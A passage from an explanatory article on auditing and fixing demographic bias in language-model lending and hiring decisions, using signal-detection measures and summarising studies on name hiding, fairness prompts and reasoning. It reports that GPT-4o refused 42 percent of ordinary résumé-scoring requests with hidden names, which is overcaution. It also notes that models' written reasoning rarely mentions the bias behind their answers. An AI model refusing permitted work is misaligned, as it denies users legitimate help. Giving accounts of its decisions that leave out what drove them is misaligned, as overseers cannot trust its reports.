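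A criterion shift of zero is not always the right target either. If a guideline sets different conditions for men and women, changing the patient's sex can change the correct answer, and the auditor has to relabel the case. Some models may tend not to make such distinctions. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions where the benchmark's designers considered different treatment of groups justified. Asking the models to decide whether the difference mattered before answering gave the best results in 28 of 40 comparisons. The researchers think that models otherwise use equal treatment as a shortcut.

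## Choosing a remedy that changes the right quantity

Two remedies can narrow an approval gap equally but produce very different systems. Axt and Lai compare the better-informed hiring company from the first section with one that is only warned about favoritism. Either remedy changes the company's hires from 35 men and 15 women to 27 men and 23 women. But the warned company still makes 40 errors, now split almost evenly between the sexes.

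Better information raises d' from 0.59 to 2.93 but only about halves the criterion shift. The warning leaves d' at about 0.5 and reduces the shift to 0.21. The company with better information still has a marked double standard, while the company given the warning wrongly hires or rejects five times as many people.

### When the bar is wrong for everyone

If a model is too strict with both groups, the remedy is a more lenient threshold for everyone. This can make a double standard look smaller without reducing it. In the earlier example with a d' of 1.5 and a criterion shift of 0.2, lowering general strictness from 1.5 to 1.0 raises the approval ratio from 0.76 to 0.81, just above the four-fifths benchmark. The shift is still 0.2, and for every thousand applicants in each group, group B now loses 47 approvals to the double standard instead of 33.

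There may still be good reasons to loosen the model. If a wrong approval costs k times as much as a wrong denial, the best common threshold is:

best c = ln(k × (1 − q)/q) ÷ d'

When half of the applicants are qualified, a c of 1.5 makes sense only if a wrong approval costs about 9.5 times as much as a wrong denial. A c of 1.0 implies a ratio of about 4.5. Comparing these figures with its actual losses gives a lender a better basis for choosing a threshold than the approval ratio does.

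Rewriting the system prompt or steering the model can change how strict it is, but both methods are imprecise. A lender can instead ask the model for a score and set the cutoff in software, though the cutoff then has to be reset for each model. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score the same résumés from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores averaged about 3.8, and the other four models' averaged about 6.5 to 7.0. A cutoff of 6 would be strict for Claude's scores and lenient for the others.

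### Why less noise reduces the gap

A double standard affects only applicants near the bar, and a model with a high d' leaves few of them there when the bar is moderate. With a criterion shift of 0.2 and half of each group qualified, the approval gap is:

| General strictness | d' = 0 | d' = 1.5 | d' = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 points | 6.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 1.5 | 2.6 points | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

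With a strict bar, better discrimination widens the gap instead, as the second row shows. The effect also depends on whether the shift stays at 0.2 as noise falls, because criteria are measured in units of that noise. If the model marks down group B by a fixed amount of merit, doubling d' from 1.5 to 3 also doubles the shift to 0.4, and the gap at zero strictness falls only from 6.0 points to 5.2.

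### What worked on people

Axt and Lai tested several remedies in eight studies with 7,921 people. Most of the studies used the Judgment Bias Task, the honor-society test described earlier. The shift here is the criterion for less attractive applicants minus the criterion for more attractive ones, except in the second row, which compares political parties:

| Change | d' without it | d' with it | Shift without it | Shift with it |
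|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the photograph | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.12 | none |
| Hide the party | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.14 | none |
| Limit decisions to 1.8 seconds | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Limit decisions to 1.5 seconds | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Force a 4.5-second wait | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Warn about favoring attractive people | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Warn and force the wait | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

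Hiding attractiveness removed a difference in criteria (−0.13 for more attractive applicants and −0.01 for less attractive ones). It also made people more accurate, perhaps because they paid more attention to grades and letters. Time limits changed noise but not bias. The forced wait improved sensitivity without reliably changing the shift, while the warning alone changed the shift but not sensitivity.

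The time limits also show that noise can have little effect on the approval gap. The 1.8-second limit cut d' by more than a third, but because the extra errors fell on both groups, by the formulas above it would widen the gap only from about 6.0 to 6.4 points.

The warning named attractiveness, which most participants said they did not want to use. Axt and Lai caution that such a warning might work less well for race or gender, where people may dismiss the idea that they are biased or may already be trying hard not to be.

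In *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) asked other researchers to submit remedies that did not mention attractiveness. They tested 30 remedies on the same task, with more than 20,000 participants over four rounds. Most had no reliable effect. In the first round, none of the seven remedies that taught people about bias reduced the criterion shift, and neither did telling people that they would have to justify a decision.

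The remedies that did something mostly told people how to judge the applications. These are results from the second round:

| Remedy | Accepted | d' | General strictness | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 1.02 | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| Accept anyone who meets two of three stated cutoffs | 48% | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Accept anyone above the pool's stated averages overall | 39% | 1.62 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
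| Write your own rule after estimating the averages | 48% | 1.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Practice with feedback | 51% | 1.11 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Choose one qualification and judge by it | 51% | 0.85 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| Apply two cutoffs, with exceptions for near misses | 52% | 0.79 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

The two simplest rules improved both sensitivity and the shift, and did so again among people who said they had hiring experience. But the rule based on averages also made people much stricter. An employer who adopted it to treat applicants more equally would have turned away many qualified people from both groups. The last two rules reduced favoritism but led to more errors, so Roy and colleagues dropped them from later rounds.

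The two successful rules closely tracked the formula that defined a qualified applicant, an advantage that real employers lack. A hiring manager might apply a simple rule just as consistently and still pick the wrong people.

### Hiding the group from a language model

Hiding the group from a language model works almost by definition if nothing else in the file reveals it. Hoffstedde and colleagues gave their five models 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, under 12 pairs of male and female names. The models scored women about 0.16 points higher on average. Software that replaced the names with a placeholder removed nearly all of the difference, but the male and female versions were then identical, so only random variation could make their scores differ.

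Average scores hardly changed, which suggests that hiding the names did not make the models stricter or more lenient. The résumés were not labeled as qualified or unqualified, so we don't know whether hiding names also improves a model's sensitivity, as it did with people. GPT-4o refused 42 percent of the requests with hidden names, so the researchers had to exclude it from that part of the analysis. If a lender's software treats refusals as denials, hiding names could remove a small double standard but make the system much stricter.

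Real applications contain other clues to ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on résumés that had no names but included languages, hobbies, clubs and volunteer work typical of different groups in Singapore. The models they checked could identify ethnicity and gender from these details nearly every time, and résumés with details associated with Chinese and white men got better outcomes. When the researchers removed languages, Gemini 3 Flash's score for identifying ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect.

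The details were deliberately stereotypical, so real résumés may reveal less. Removing such details can also hide evidence of merit. Tan and colleagues chose jobs with no language requirement, but for a job that requires Tamil, hiding languages would lower d', perhaps more for one group than for the other.

Wording can also carry group information. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. The male versions had stereotypically male descriptions such as "decisive", and the female versions had stereotypically female ones such as "empathetic". On average, the male versions received estimates 1 to 3 percent higher. In a follow-up that varied names and descriptions separately, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the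 gap wherever their effect was detectable, so hiding them would have left the rest. That share depends on how strongly the researchers worded the descriptions, and the study measured salary estimates rather than approval decisions.

### Telling the model to be fair, or to think

Instructions are less reliable. Some nearly removed the disparities in the early tests of Claude 2.0 and in the mortgage experiment, but Hoffstedde and colleagues found no significant reduction when they told models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely. The preference for women was 0.14 points with the instruction and 0.16 without it, though they tried only one wording. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias prompts failed once the researchers added realistic context. When Keita and colleagues themselves gave models the role of a "senior HR expert"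 with fairness training, every model still gave men higher salaries.

The warning that worked well on people therefore has no reliable equivalent for language models. One possible reason is that people in the experiments were mostly unaware of their favoritism and could correct for it once told, while a model may have no similar way to monitor its own decisions.

In one test, step-by-step reasoning made AI models more likely to give different answers for profiles that differed only in sex or race, whereas the forced wait had made people more accurate without adding bias. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, gave pairs of such profiles to three open models of 32 billion parameters, which predicted income, reoffending and credit default with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning resolved 620 disagreements within pairs and created 3,508 new ones, so the share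 of pairs with different answers rose from 1.7 to 8.6 percent.

Pan and colleagues interpret this as reasoning creating more bias than it removes. But the gap between the groups' overall rates widened in four of the nine tests, narrowed in four and barely changed in one, never by more than 3.5 points, so many of the new disagreements probably canceled out. Each model always chose its most likely next word, which rules out ordinary sampling noise, but a small change in the input can still change the outcome of a long chain of reasoning. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, would show how many disagreements arise from small input changes alone. The data sets also record what happened to each person, so the researchers could calculate d' and c for each group and see whether reasoning improved the predictions.

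Asking the model for a short explanation before its decision is not a safe remedy either. Tan and colleagues found that it did not consistently improve fairness and worsened disparities for some models.

### When the model reads applications poorly

Low or unequal sensitivity calls for better evidence or a better model. If the model judges group B inaccurately because its applicants have short credit histories, the lender could add rent payments or bank records. If the prompt leaves the standard vague, the lender could spell it out, since the contest suggests that clear criteria can help a great deal. The same may be true for language models, since Claude Haiku's least consistent decision in the clinical tests described earlier was one for which it had no written criteria.

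A more accurate model may not treat groups more equally. Raising d' from 2 to 3 for group A and from 1 to 1.2 for group B would help both groups but widen the sensitivity gap from 1.0 to 1.8. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared general-purpose models with one built for hiring on both accuracy and bias. Buyers should ask for both figures, broken down by group.

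### Different thresholds for different groups

If the model produces scores, the operator could also offset a double standard by lowering the cutoff for group B. For the double-standard model, reducing group B's criterion from 0.71 to 0.50 gives group B the same hit and false-alarm rates as group A.

This does not work for the poor-reading model. Lowering group B's criterion from 0.50 to about 0.35 would equalize approval rates at 38 percent, but the model would then approve 56 percent of qualified applicants and 20 percent of unqualified ones in group B, compared with 69 and 7 percent in group A. More people in group B would receive loans they could not repay, and its qualified applicants would still be approved less often than group A's.

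The legal objection is that this would be disparate treatment, even though the aim is to help. In employment, Title VII has explicitly prohibited since 1991 the use of different cutoff scores on employment tests according to race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Whether a language model's score counts as such a test may be open to argument, but few employers would want to risk a lawsuit over it.

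There is also an ethical objection. Two people with the same score would get different decisions because of their group. And because the correction would be based on an average, a group B applicant whose name the model did not associate with group B would get a bonus without having been penalized.

The reply is that the scores are already unequal. If the model takes points off a file because of the name, a single cutoff treats two files that differ only in the name differently, and the adjustment restores equal treatment. This argument is strong where a matched test has measured the penalty, but much weaker where the only evidence is a gap in approval rates, which could have other causes.

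Even where the argument holds, hiding the name usually has the same effect without setting different cutoffs. The operator could also score every file under names from both groups and use the average, which treats all applicants alike but requires more requests. Group-specific thresholds are most tempting when the model infers the group from details that the lender cannot remove. No published study seems to have tested them on a language model's approvals, and any change to the prompt or model could make the adjustment too large or too small.

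### The re-audit

After a remedy, the auditor should repeat the test and compare all three quantities with what the remedy was supposed to do:

| Remedy | Should change | Should not change |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold for everyone | General strictness | Criterion shift and d' |
| Hiding the group, or an instruction to ignore it | Criterion shift | General strictness; d' should not fall |
| Lower threshold for group B only | Criterion shift, and general strictness by half as much | d' |
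| Better evidence or a better model | d', and the sensitivity gap if there was one | General strictness and criterion shift, allowing for the change in d' |

The auditor should look at each group's criterion as well as the difference between them. Hiding names from the double-standard model could leave both groups with a criterion of 0.50 or both with 0.71. The shift would be zero either way, but at 0.71 group B would gain nothing and group A would lose approvals.

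When d' changes, the auditor should divide each shift by d' before comparing the shifts, just as after a change in temperature. If better evidence raises d' and the model still requires the same extra merit from group B, the shift will grow while its ratio to d' stays the same.

A name-swap test is useless once the system hides names, because both copies of each file become identical. The auditor needs files in which other details, such as languages or clubs, reveal the applicant's group, and should run them through the lender's own redaction software. The auditor should also count refusals again.

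It is best to run the old and new systems side by side on new files. A prompt chosen for repair because it had the largest shift of several will probably show a smaller shift the second time, even if nothing has changed. With 800 matched decisions for each system, the 95 percent interval for a change in the shift is about 0.16 either way, so a small test cannot show that a quantity stayed the same.

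The model's explanations cannot replace this comparison. *Thought Branches* (2025), which studied how a small open model decided whom to interview, notes that models' written reasoning almost never mentions racial or gender bias, even when changing the candidate's name changes how often they answer yes.
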